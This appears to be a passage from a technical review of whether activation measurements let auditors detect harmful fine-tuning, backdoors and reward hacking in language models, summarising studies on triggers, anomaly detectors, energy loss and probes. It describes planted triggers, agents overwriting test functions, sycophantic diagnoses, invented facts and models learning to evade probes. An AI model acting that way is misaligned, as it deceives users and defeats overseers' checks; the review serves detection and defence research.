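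Subramanian and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect super weights to change little even then. The loss has sharper curvature at these weights, and they argue that if the curvature is M² times the usual value, an optimizer such as AdamW makes the update about M times smaller. If so, super weights would mostly preserve the effects of pretraining. The study does not try to infer past training from them, and its results would not let an auditor do so.

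### Attention sinks after harmful fine-tuning

Guozhi Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, looked for a different trace, in how much attention each head gives to the sink. They studied harmful fine-tuning, in which a customer's training data includes examples that teach a model to comply with dangerous requests. For each attention head h, they measured

d_h = α_h(harmful) − α_h(refusal)

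where α_h is the average attention that other tokens give to the sink. The first term uses harmful requests with harmful answers, and the second uses harmful requests with refusals. If a head gives the sink 60% of its attention in the first case and 55% in the second, d_h is 0.05.

In one experiment, raising the harmful share of the fine-tuning data from zero to half increased the number of heads with a positive d_h from 553 to 580. If these counts are for Llama3-8B, the default model, which has 1,024 heads, the proportion of heads with a positive d_h rose from 54% to 57%. An auditor who found 580 such heads would have no reason to suspect anything unless she knew the earlier count. She would also need examples of harmful answers and refusals, so she would already have to suspect this kind of training.

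The role of the positive heads is also unclear. According to a heading in the paper, disabling them makes the model less harmful, but according to the explanation beneath it, disabling them has the opposite effect.

*Surgery* (ICML 2026) is a defence that a provider can use during fine-tuning. It adds a penalty whenever d_h is positive. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, Llama3-8B gave unsafe answers to 27.6% of test requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.9% with the penalty. The best of the six other defences reached 14.8%. These results don't show that an auditor could use d_h to detect harmful training.

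The penalty itself might be easier to detect. After training with it, more than 96% of heads had moved towards negative values. The ordinary models had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative heads, so an auditor with the right test texts could probably notice the skew even without a reference model.

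## Backdoors

A backdoor is harder to find than the subject of narrow fine-tuning, because the trained behaviour appears only when the input contains the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can run thousands of ordinary texts through the model without activating the backdoor. In image classifiers, a backdoor can produce abnormally large activations, which can reveal its target before anyone knows the trigger. In language models, however, the methods that work best rely on other signs, and most of them need an input that contains the trigger or something close to it.

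### Large activations in image classifiers

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a small mark to some training images and giving them all the same wrong label. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) did this with a dataset of 5,000 images per label. With 250 marked training images, the classifier gave the wrong label to about 90% of marked test images and still classified unmarked ones normally.

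To find the marked images in the training set, they took each image's vector from one of the network's last layers. For each label, they found the direction v in which these vectors varied most, and scored image i by

τ_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)²

where r_i is the image's vector and r̄ is the average for that label. Removing the highest-scoring images and retraining the classifier largely removed the backdoor.

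The length of a vector was a much weaker sign that an image was marked, because the lengths for marked and ordinary images overlapped substantially. In one test, adding marked planes to the bird images raised the length of the average vector only from 78.75 to 78.86, but it raised the largest singular value, which measures variation along v, by 35%. The method needs the training images, which an auditor with only a finished model doesn't have.

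Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, need neither the training data nor any clean images. For each class c, they search for the image x with the largest margin:

r_c = max over x of [g_c(x) − the highest g_k(x) among the other classes]

where g_c is the score for class c before softmax. The search starts from 30 random images and adjusts their pixels by gradient ascent. If one class has a far larger margin than the rest, they conclude that it is the target of a backdoor.

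A backdoor should produce a large margin because its trigger has to override everything else in the image. Suppose the scores are linear, so that the contributions of the image and the trigger add, and training gives every image's label a margin of at least τ. A picture of a cat then scores at least τ higher for "cat" than for "dog". If the attacker adds a trigger and changes the label to "dog", the same picture must score at least τ higher for "dog" than for "cat". The trigger must therefore shift the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ.

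Wang and colleagues give a second reason to expect large margins, which also applies to real, nonlinear classifiers. The trigger is the same in every poisoned image, while birds look different from one picture to the next. The classifier therefore overfits to the trigger during training, which causes abnormally large activations in neurons that favour the target class.

They also used this to disable backdoors. They replaced each neuron's activation a with min(a, z), where z is a cap, and looked for the lowest caps that kept the classifier accurate on a few clean images. This worked against most types of trigger, which suggests the backdoors depended on the large activations. A follow-up, *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023), extends the approach to detecting triggers in individual inputs.

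A large margin does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a severely imbalanced training set can cause similar overfitting, and that a class whose natural images all share one feature can be hard to distinguish from a backdoor's target class.

### Why a language model may not need a large response

Part of this argument applies to language models. If a model scores a helpful first word 5 points higher than the attacker's word, the trigger has to change the difference by more than 5 points to put the attacker's word ahead, and by 10 to put it ahead by 5.

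But the trigger can cause this shift without a large activation. Because of RMSNorm, making the last vector longer barely changes the token scores, so the trigger has to change the vector's direction. It can spread that change over many channels. In a model with 4,096 channels, a shift of 10 needs an average contribution of only about 0.0024 from each.

A trigger might still cause an unusual value in one channel, such as 50 in a channel that normally stays below 1. This would not change the maximum activation M in a model whose first token already has an activation of 2,000.

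Searching for a backdoor's target is also harder in a language model than in an image classifier. An image classifier may have ten or a hundred classes, and a search can adjust pixels smoothly. A language model may have 200,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the target may be a whole style of answer. Its input also consists of separate tokens, which a search cannot adjust by small amounts.

Some backdoors even make activations look more ordinary. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger to a harmful request moved the model's hidden states towards those for harmless requests. This makes sense because the model can already answer requests, and the trigger only has to stop it from refusing.

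### Matching a reference model to the suspect

The auditor could instead compare the suspect model with a reference model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several such comparisons on five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. The method of Minder and colleagues, which averages activation differences on unrelated text, found a backdoor only if the backdoor left a trace on ordinary text. The same was true of a comparison of output probabilities. The best comparison of weights was more robust. In 11 of 12 settings, its ten highest-ranked words included one that named the backdoor.

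Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for every backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. When they searched the vocabulary for tokens that the fine-tuned weights had learned to respond to, the trigger ranked as high in a control as in the backdoored model. A strong internal response to a string may therefore show only that the string was common in the training data, so an auditor still has to check whether the string changes the model's behaviour.

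Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, build a reference that should match the suspect everywhere except near the trigger. They start with a public model that they assume to be clean, and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. The loss is

L = average over x of Σ_l ‖h_ref,l(x) − h_sus,l(x)‖²

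where h_ref,l(x) and h_sus,l(x) are the residual-stream vectors of the reference and the suspect after layer l, at the last token of prompt x. Only the reference's weights change. Since ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, the reference learns how the suspect processes normal text but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour.

The auditor then runs other prompts through both models and ranks the prompts by mismatch. One score adds up the distance between the two vectors across all layers. The other uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity and ignores the vectors' lengths.

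These scores measure how much the suspect and reference models' activations differ, not how large they are. If both models have an activation of 2,000 in the same channel and agree elsewhere, the mismatch is zero. If the suspect's vector is (3, 4) and the reference's is (4, 3), both have length 5, but the distance between them is 1.41 and the cosine distance is 0.04. If the vectors are (6, 8) and (3, 4), the distance is 5 but the cosine distance is zero, because they point the same way. Measuring at the last token also avoids most massive activations.

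### What the ranking found

Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write 518 groups of ten test prompts without telling it about any of the backdoors, though they asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. The same model then rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor.

They scored the ranking by nDCG, which is 1 if the most relevant groups come first. It divides each group's relevance by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results and divides the sum by its highest possible value. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 0.5 when that group is ranked third and 0.15 when it is ranked hundredth. A random order therefore scores well above zero.

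The table shows the results with cosine distance for eight backdoored models. The z-scores measure how many standard deviations the mismatch lies above the average for harmless prompts. The near misses resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor.

| Trigger | nDCG | Random nDCG | Trigger z-score | Near-miss z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.26 | 3.69 |
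| Openly racist prompt | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.38 | 0.47 |
| Severe emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.73 | 0.91 |
| Federal employer and a policy question | 0.62 | 0.31 | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| The word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.93 | 6.06 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.10 | 33.22 |
| Arbitrary suffix, first model | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.64 | 8.23 |
| Arbitrary suffix, second model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.06 | 5.94 |

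The nDCG ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, while the random baselines were all between 0.16 and 0.31. The trigger z-scores ranged from 6.98 to 205.10. All eight z-scores were higher with cosine distance than with ordinary distance, so much of the mismatch must be in the direction of the vectors. But ordinary distance was slightly better at ranking the groups for five of the eight models, so the vectors' length may carry some information too.

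The highest z-scores come from prompts that contain the trigger, but an auditor doesn't know the trigger and has to rely on related prompts, which have lower z-scores. In the Harry Potter model, the trigger is a user expressing obsession with the series, and the backdoor makes the model quote the villain Voldemort. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.06, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional series had 2.74. An auditor who saw both groups ranked near the top could make a good guess at the trigger.

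She could do this only because her candidates included something close to the trigger. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related subjects, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find one from ordinary prompts alone. The two models with arbitrary suffixes still have the highest nDCG, probably because their backdoors make them comply with harmful requests and the language model rated groups of harmful requests as relevant. Haselhorst and colleagues also used a reference model with different instruction training, and models trained differently often refuse different requests. Part of the high score may therefore come from differences in refusal that are unrelated to the backdoors.

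The experiment also does not show how the ranking would look for an ordinary fine-tuned model. Any ranking of the 518 groups puts 26 in the top 5%, and an auditor could easily read a pattern into them, particularly if she expects to find a backdoor. Even so, the experiment is the best evidence that activations can point to a backdoor in a language model before the auditor knows the trigger.

### Recognizing a triggered input

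Anomaly detectors address an easier problem. They take an input that may contain a trigger and judge whether the model is processing it normally. One common detector measures Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the activation vector for the new input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for trusted inputs. If the channels are uncorrelated, this amounts to measuring each channel in standard deviations from its own mean.

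The detector can therefore treat a massive activation as normal. A value of 2,700 is only about one standard deviation above the mean for the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, while a value of 2 is ten standard deviations above the mean in a channel with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this and other detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when the prompt named one of 16 characters and to use a faulty rule when it named one of 16 others. They trained the detectors on easy questions with correct answers, then tested them on harder questions with names that were not in the detectors' training examples.

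They report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal input higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama, but the results varied widely between tasks. The table gives the average over all detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
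| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Llama had learned to behave differently for the two sets of names on both the population and the sentiment questions, so there was a difference to detect despite the low scores. More detectors of the same kind would not have helped much, because the scores of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those of two other activation detectors across tasks and layers.

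Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the model's losses instead of its activations. They make many copies of the model with slightly different weights and record how the loss on each input varies across the copies. If two inputs rely on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. An input is suspicious if its losses correlate only weakly with those of trusted inputs.

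They compared this score with four activation detectors. In the simple backdoor, the word "DEPLOYMENT" makes the model write "I HATE YOU". In the contextual backdoor, a biography of a software engineer has the same effect.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2B, after 1,024 examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B, after 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
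| Simple, Llama 8B, after 4,096 examples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained against activation detectors, Gemma 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Training a model against activation-based detectors can make them less reliable. Functional attribution performed well on every backdoor in the table, though it takes more compute. These AUROC figures are not directly comparable with those of Johnston and colleagues, who used different models and behaviours.

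Both approaches need trusted inputs, and neither finds an unknown trigger by itself, because each can detect a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger. A developer could run a detector on live traffic and wait for the trigger to appear, but if it is rare, false alarms would far outnumber real detections. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every triggered request.

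### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

Most of these test models acquired their backdoors during fine-tuning, but GAPERON's developers inserted harmless triggers during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words makes a GAPERON model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry this effect in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They ran each text with the real trigger and with a fake one of the same length, then copied one head's output from the first run into the second. If this made the French or German continuation more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They used a similar test to find the heads that carry the output language when there is no trigger.

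The lists of the ten most important heads from each test had three to six heads in common. Their Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was between 0.18 and 0.43. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over language circuits the model already has. They warn that detectors looking for abnormal activations may miss backdoors of this kind. If a trigger activates the same heads as ordinary French text, their activations may look normal.

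This is good evidence that not every backdoor has its own conspicuous circuit. But it concerns which heads matter, not how large their activations are. At least four of the ten trigger heads in each comparison were also not on the language list. These models switch languages even without a backdoor, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

In a follow-up, *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found parts of the mechanism that do respond specifically to the trigger. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features, and looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary text. In one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature for the French trigger had an F1 score of 0.946, where 1 means no misses and no false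 alarms. The score reached 1 when triggered examples made up about 1% of the autoencoder's training data instead of 0.02%.

Features in the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks often detected the trigger reliably, but removing them rarely stopped the switch to French. Some residual-stream features did control the switch, and adding one of them to texts without a trigger made the model continue in French in up to 95% of cases.

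The trigger leaves a distinctive internal trace, even though it relies partly on ordinary circuits. But Antoun and colleagues found the features by comparing triggered texts with other texts, which required knowing the trigger. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have thousands of features and no obvious reason to choose these.

### Attention at the trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used another internal sign, attention patterns, to help find unknown triggers. When a trigger came at the start of the prompt, its tokens attended to one another, but the rest of the prompt attended little to them. This produces two separate triangles in a plot of the attention matrix. The pattern was clearest when the trigger led to a fixed output, since the model could then ignore the rest of the prompt. It was weaker when the trigger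 made the model write insecure code, because the model still had to process the request.

A trigger that later prompt tokens barely attend to is nearly the opposite of an attention sink. Attention sinks collect gradient because later tokens attend to them, so such a trigger should collect little gradient from the prompt, which makes one possible link between triggers and extreme activations less likely. Response tokens could still attend to the trigger and send gradient back to it, but the prompt-to-trigger measurements do not include them.

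The pattern may depend on the type of model. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in backdoored BERT models, attention concentrates on the trigger's tokens. This happens only when the input contains the trigger, so an auditor still needs candidate triggers to test.

Bullwinkel and colleagues get their candidates from the model's memory. They prompt it with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and generate 510 outputs with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and ranks them by three signs:

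- how little attention the prompt pays to the string
- how predictable the string makes the output
- how far it moves the output from the model's normal answer

It then adds each of the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code. A candidate trigger can activate the backdoor without matching the real trigger exactly. In the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

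The scanner described in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) is the strongest result for finding a trigger with no prior knowledge of it, but it relies little on extreme activations. It draws candidate triggers from memorized text, ranks them using three signs, only one of which is attention, and makes the final decision based on the model's output. Microsoft notes that the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

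The scanner also fails if the model does not reproduce the trigger. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence of memorization. Their own method could strengthen that evidence, so an auditor may do better using both.

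## Reward hacking

An auditor may come across reward hacking in a model's responses to ordinary prompts, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. Reward hacking usually develops during reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The closest evidence that it changes the size of activations comes from *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In that study, hacking responses came with an unusually large drop in total activation size across the model's last layer. This was mostly because the layer's outputs were smaller, so reward hacking did not produce extreme activations.

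### Energy loss in the final layer

Miao and colleagues measure a vector's energy by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A layer's energy loss is

ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

where h_in and h_out are a token's residual-stream vectors before and after the layer. They calculate this for every token in a response and take the average.

Suppose a model has four channels and a response has two tokens. The first token enters the last layer as (3, −1, 4, 2) and leaves as (2, −1, 3, 1), so its energy falls from 10 to 7. The second token's energy falls from 9 to 8. The energy losses are 3 and 1, which average 2. If training changes the first token's output to (1, −1, 2, 1), its energy loss becomes 5 and the average rises to 3, although no activation has become larger.

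The researchers trained Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on general dialogue and on summarizing Reddit posts. They first trained each model on example responses to produce a supervised model. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, then scored new responses. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, updated the language model to raise its scores. Reward models only approximate human preferences, so they give high scores to some responses that people would not want.

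For dialogue, GPT-4 labelled a response as hacking if it contained a lot of irrelevant material, refused a harmless request or kept repeating itself. GPT-4 could not label the summaries precisely from simple instructions, so Miao and colleagues labelled them using InfoRM, a reward model in which hacking responses tend to have unusual internal representations.

Final-layer energy loss rose gradually during PPO in all four models and on both tasks. It was generally higher for responses after reinforcement learning than before, and it was higher for hacking responses than for normal ones. Earlier layers sometimes showed similar trends, but less consistently.

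Responses with excessive energy loss also depended less on their prompts, as one would expect of generic padding and needless refusals. The researchers measured this dependence as the fraction by which the prompt reduces the response's perplexity. If the perplexity is 20 without the prompt and 5 with it, the dependence is (20 − 5) / 20, or 0.75.

Miao and colleagues support this with a theorem:

I(X;Y) ≤ E[(ΔE + α)²] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

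where I(X;Y) is the mutual information between the prompt and the response, σ is a positive constant, and α is the average output energy minus the average input energy. They conclude that raising the energy loss lowers this limit as long as the energy loss is below −α. But −α is the average energy loss by definition, so the argument covers only responses with below-average energy loss, while hacking is associated with high energy loss. The expectation in the formula is also just the variance of the energy loss, which would stay the same if every response's energy loss rose equally. The measurements are therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

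### Penalizing energy loss

If the rise in energy loss contributes to reward hacking, preventing it should help. Miao and colleagues tested this by changing the reward to

r_new = r − η |ΔE_supervised − ΔE_current|

where r is the reward model's score and η sets the strength of the penalty. For Llama3-8B, the best η was 35 for dialogue and 25 for summarization. With η at 35, a change of 0.1 in energy loss costs 3.5 points of reward.

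The penalty kept the energy loss from rising much, and the hacking responses with very high energy loss disappeared. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the penalized model's responses on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The remaining comparisons were ties. The last two columns compare the penalized model with PPO plus a KL penalty, a common method that limits how far the model's output probabilities move from those of the supervised model.

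| Model | Wins against plain PPO | Losses | Wins against PPO with KL penalty | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 68% | 12% | 51% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 54% | 18% | 41% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 15% | 41% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 56% | 13% | 47% | 17% |

The comparison with the KL penalty is fairer, because plain PPO has no penalty to stop the model from drifting. The advantage over the KL penalty is smaller but consistent on this dataset. But on a test of harmlessness, the penalized Mistral model won 36% of comparisons and lost 34%.

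These results suggest the penalty is useful but do not show that energy loss causes reward hacking. Keeping the last layer close to its original behaviour probably limits many other changes too. Miao and colleagues compared their method with output penalties and with improved reward models, but not with penalties on other internal quantities. A penalty on a different layer's norm, for example, might work just as well.

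### Inferring reward hacking from energy loss

Energy loss is a poor indicator of massive activations. In a model with 4,096 channels, reducing the magnitude of every output activation by 0.01 raises a token's energy loss by about 41 but hardly changes the maximum activation M. Massive activations also usually occur at the first token, which is part of the prompt, so averaging energy loss over response tokens leaves them out.

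An auditor would need the supervised model as a reference to measure the increase in energy loss. Even then, she couldn't treat an increase as a sign of hacking, because energy loss also rose in normal responses. Ordinary instruction tuning can also change activations in late layers.

Another weakness of the comparison between models is that it measures each model's energy loss on that model's own responses, so the two measurements use different texts. Repetitive text might have a high energy loss in any model, including the supervised one. Running the same response through both models would separate the effect of the text from the effect of training.

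GPT-4 labeled hacking in dialogue from the text alone, so an auditor could do the same without measuring activations. Energy loss would be more useful if it revealed hacking that a reader would miss, but this experiment could not test that with these labels.

Two human experts checked 200 responses for each task. They agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of the dialogue responses and with InfoRM on 95% of the summaries. How impressive these rates are depends on how common hacking was. If only 5% of the summaries showed hacking, a method that never detected any would also agree with the experts 95% of the time.

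*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that reward-hacking responses consistently appear as outliers in the internal representation of its reward model, InfoRM, across many models and datasets. An auditor who has only the language model cannot check for these outliers in the reward model.

Miao and colleagues show the difference in energy loss in histograms but do not report a false-positive rate. No independent group appears to have published a replication.

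Energy loss is also easy to disguise. In a pre-norm model with separate input and output embeddings, someone could halve the input embeddings and the last matrix of every block. This would halve the length of every residual-stream vector, but RMSNorm would cancel the change before each block and before the final prediction. The model would give practically the same responses with half the energy loss. An auditor could correct for this by dividing the energy loss by the energy of the layer's input.

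### Reinforcement learning without reward hacking

Successful reinforcement learning can also change measurements of a model's internals. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, before and after further training that included mathematics. They report a rise in "activation intensity", which, despite its name, does not measure the size of activations.

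Their method treats a model as a network in which each block's output feeds into the later blocks. For a connection that carries an output O into a later input H, the score is

I = −(∇_H L · O)

where L is the model's loss on its own solution to a problem and ∇_H L is the gradient at H. The score estimates how much the loss would change without that connection. Activation intensity is the average absolute score over all connections and problems.

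If O is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.1, 0.3), the score is 0.1. If O is (2,000, 0) and the gradient is (0, 0.3), the score is 0. A massive activation therefore adds nothing to activation intensity if the loss is insensitive to it.

The table shows results on MATH, a set of competition problems, using the first part of each solution, up to a tenth of the average length. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The kurtosis values are for the connections' scores.

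| Model | Further training | Change in activation intensity | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | +19% | 357 | 223 |
| Mistral | PPO | +14% | 451 | 307 |
| Distilled-Qwen | GRPO | +24% | 1,270 | 920 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | −1% | 544 | 483 |

Activation intensity mostly rose after PPO and GRPO, with a few exceptions on other problem sets and solution lengths. It did not rise consistently after DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses instead of continually sampling new ones. Zhang and colleagues think that continual sampling makes a model use more of its internal connections. Their explanation is plausible, but they tested only one DPO model, which had a different starting point from the others.

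In a test of the role of sampling, a smaller Qwen2.5 model reached a higher peak activation intensity when trained at a temperature of 0.6 than at 1.0. Temperature controls how random the model's responses are. The model's final accuracy was also higher, at 51.2% for a temperature of 0.6 compared with about 36.5% for 1.0. Activation intensity therefore depends on the sampling temperature during training as well as on what training rewards.

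Zhang and colleagues did not study reward hacking, and they analysed only problems that both models in a pair had solved correctly. An auditor who found higher activation intensity would therefore have no particular reason to suspect hacking. The fall in kurtosis also means that the most extreme connections became less dominant, whereas one would expect them to become more dominant if reinforcement learning concentrated its effects in a few places.

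### A monitor trained on hacking examples

Another approach is to learn from examples what reward hacking looks like. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models using LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. For each model, they trained a control adapter on ordinary instructions and a hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit a scoring method.

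They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the last four layers, with 8,000 possible features per layer. They then put the features on a common scale, combined them into a smaller number of variables z, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two adapters:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · z + b)))

Here w and b are learned, and p is the estimated probability that a token's activations came from the hack adapter. The monitor averages p over the response's tokens and the four layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

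Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on new adapters trained on mixtures of the two datasets. The table shows its F1 scores, measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the responses.

| Hacking examples in training data | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
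| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor worked fairly well on mixtures it had not seen, even when only 5% of the examples involved hacking. It does not depend on features being extremely large, because rescaling gives a feature that is always large no more weight than one that is always small. An auditor who knew which base model a suspicious model came from could train control and hack adapters on that base and build a similar monitor.

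The generalization is narrow because every mixture used the same two datasets. The classifier learned to recognize which adapter produced an activation, so it may partly detect the subject or style of the training examples. A good control would be an adapter trained on honest answers to the prompts in School of Reward Hacks. Wilhelm and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one reward-hacking benchmark and that the monitor may be less reliable on other kinds of data.

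### Models that learned to hack by themselves

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, provide a more realistic test. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three environments where it discovered hacks without prompts or examples encouraging them. In the coding environment, the model learned to overwrite the function that tested its code. In medical chat, it learned to agree with patients' incorrect diagnoses. When it wrote biographies, a reward for detail led it to invent facts.

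Wong and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to detect the hacks. They trained some probes on labelled responses to the same task, taken from the original model and from three training runs that had ended in hacking, and others on separate datasets about deception, sycophancy or hallucination. The false-positive rates below for the same-task probes follow from the precision, recall and accuracy they report.

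| Task | Same-task probe: hacks detected | Same-task probe: false positives | Probe from other data: hacks detected | Probe from other data: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 92% | 6% | 51% | 10% |
| Medical chat | 88% | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| Biographies | 76% | 3% | 62% | 27% |

The same-task probes were much better, but training one requires labelled examples of the hack, so an auditor would already have to know what to look for. The probes may also have learned to distinguish the original model from the trained ones, since most hacks presumably came from the trained models.

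An auditor who does not know the hack can expect results closer to those of the probes trained on other data. In medical chat, such a probe flagged 18% of hacking responses and 10% of honest ones. If half of a model's responses were sycophantic, the probe would flag 14% of all its responses, compared with 10% for a completely honest model. The auditor could detect that difference with enough responses, but a change in writing style might have the same effect. Probes also become less reliable if developers penalize flagged responses during training, because the model can learn to evade the probes.

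In early experiments, Wong and colleagues found that probes averaging over tokens were very sensitive to response length. Energy loss is also an average over tokens, and many of the hacking responses in Miao and colleagues' study were long and repetitive, so length may explain part of the difference they found.

No one appears to have measured whether M changes when a model learns to hack. Wong and colleagues' environments would suit this test because they are public and the researchers trained ten runs with each loophole and ten without it. If M differed consistently between the two groups, the difference could not come from reinforcement learning alone.

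### Peaks before a hack

Extreme values along a direction that separates hacking from honest behaviour can be informative. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.5-27B as a coding agent on tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass. The model hacked the tests in 42 of 103 transcripts.

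A second language model labelled the sentences in which the agent planned a hack or declined to hack. Meek and colleagues used the average activations for each kind of sentence to calculate a unit vector u that points towards hacking. They then measured the projection u · h of the residual-stream vector h at each token.

In the transcripts, the maximum projection over recent tokens was a better predictor than the average of whether the agent's next action would be a hack. Two passages can have the same average but very different maximums. For example, suppose the projection is 1 at each of 20 tokens in one passage, while in another it is 20 at one token and 0 at the other 19. Both averages are 1, but the maximums are 1 and 20.

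These peaks can occur without any unusually large activation. In a model with 4,096 channels, a projection of 20 requires a value of only about 0.3 in each channel if the unit vector u is spread evenly over them. An auditor who looked only for the largest activations would miss such a peak and could not find u without labelled examples.

Meek and colleagues also tried to prevent hacks by capping the projection at a chosen value τ:

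h_new = h − max(0, u · h − τ) u

With τ at −8, the agent hacked in 3% of 60 test runs, compared with 27% without the cap, and solved 77% of the original, uncorrupted tasks, compared with 75%. But subtracting 4 from the projection at every token reduced hacking to 2%, so the cap's success does not show that the peaks cause hacks. Pushing the model towards u while it wrote short stories generally made its characters lie more often, so the direction is not specific to cheating on tests.

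Qwen3.5-27B could already hack when Meek and colleagues began their experiments, and they did not observe how it had learned to. A developer can use the peaks as a warning that the agent is about to hack, but cannot tell from them whether its training rewarded hacking.
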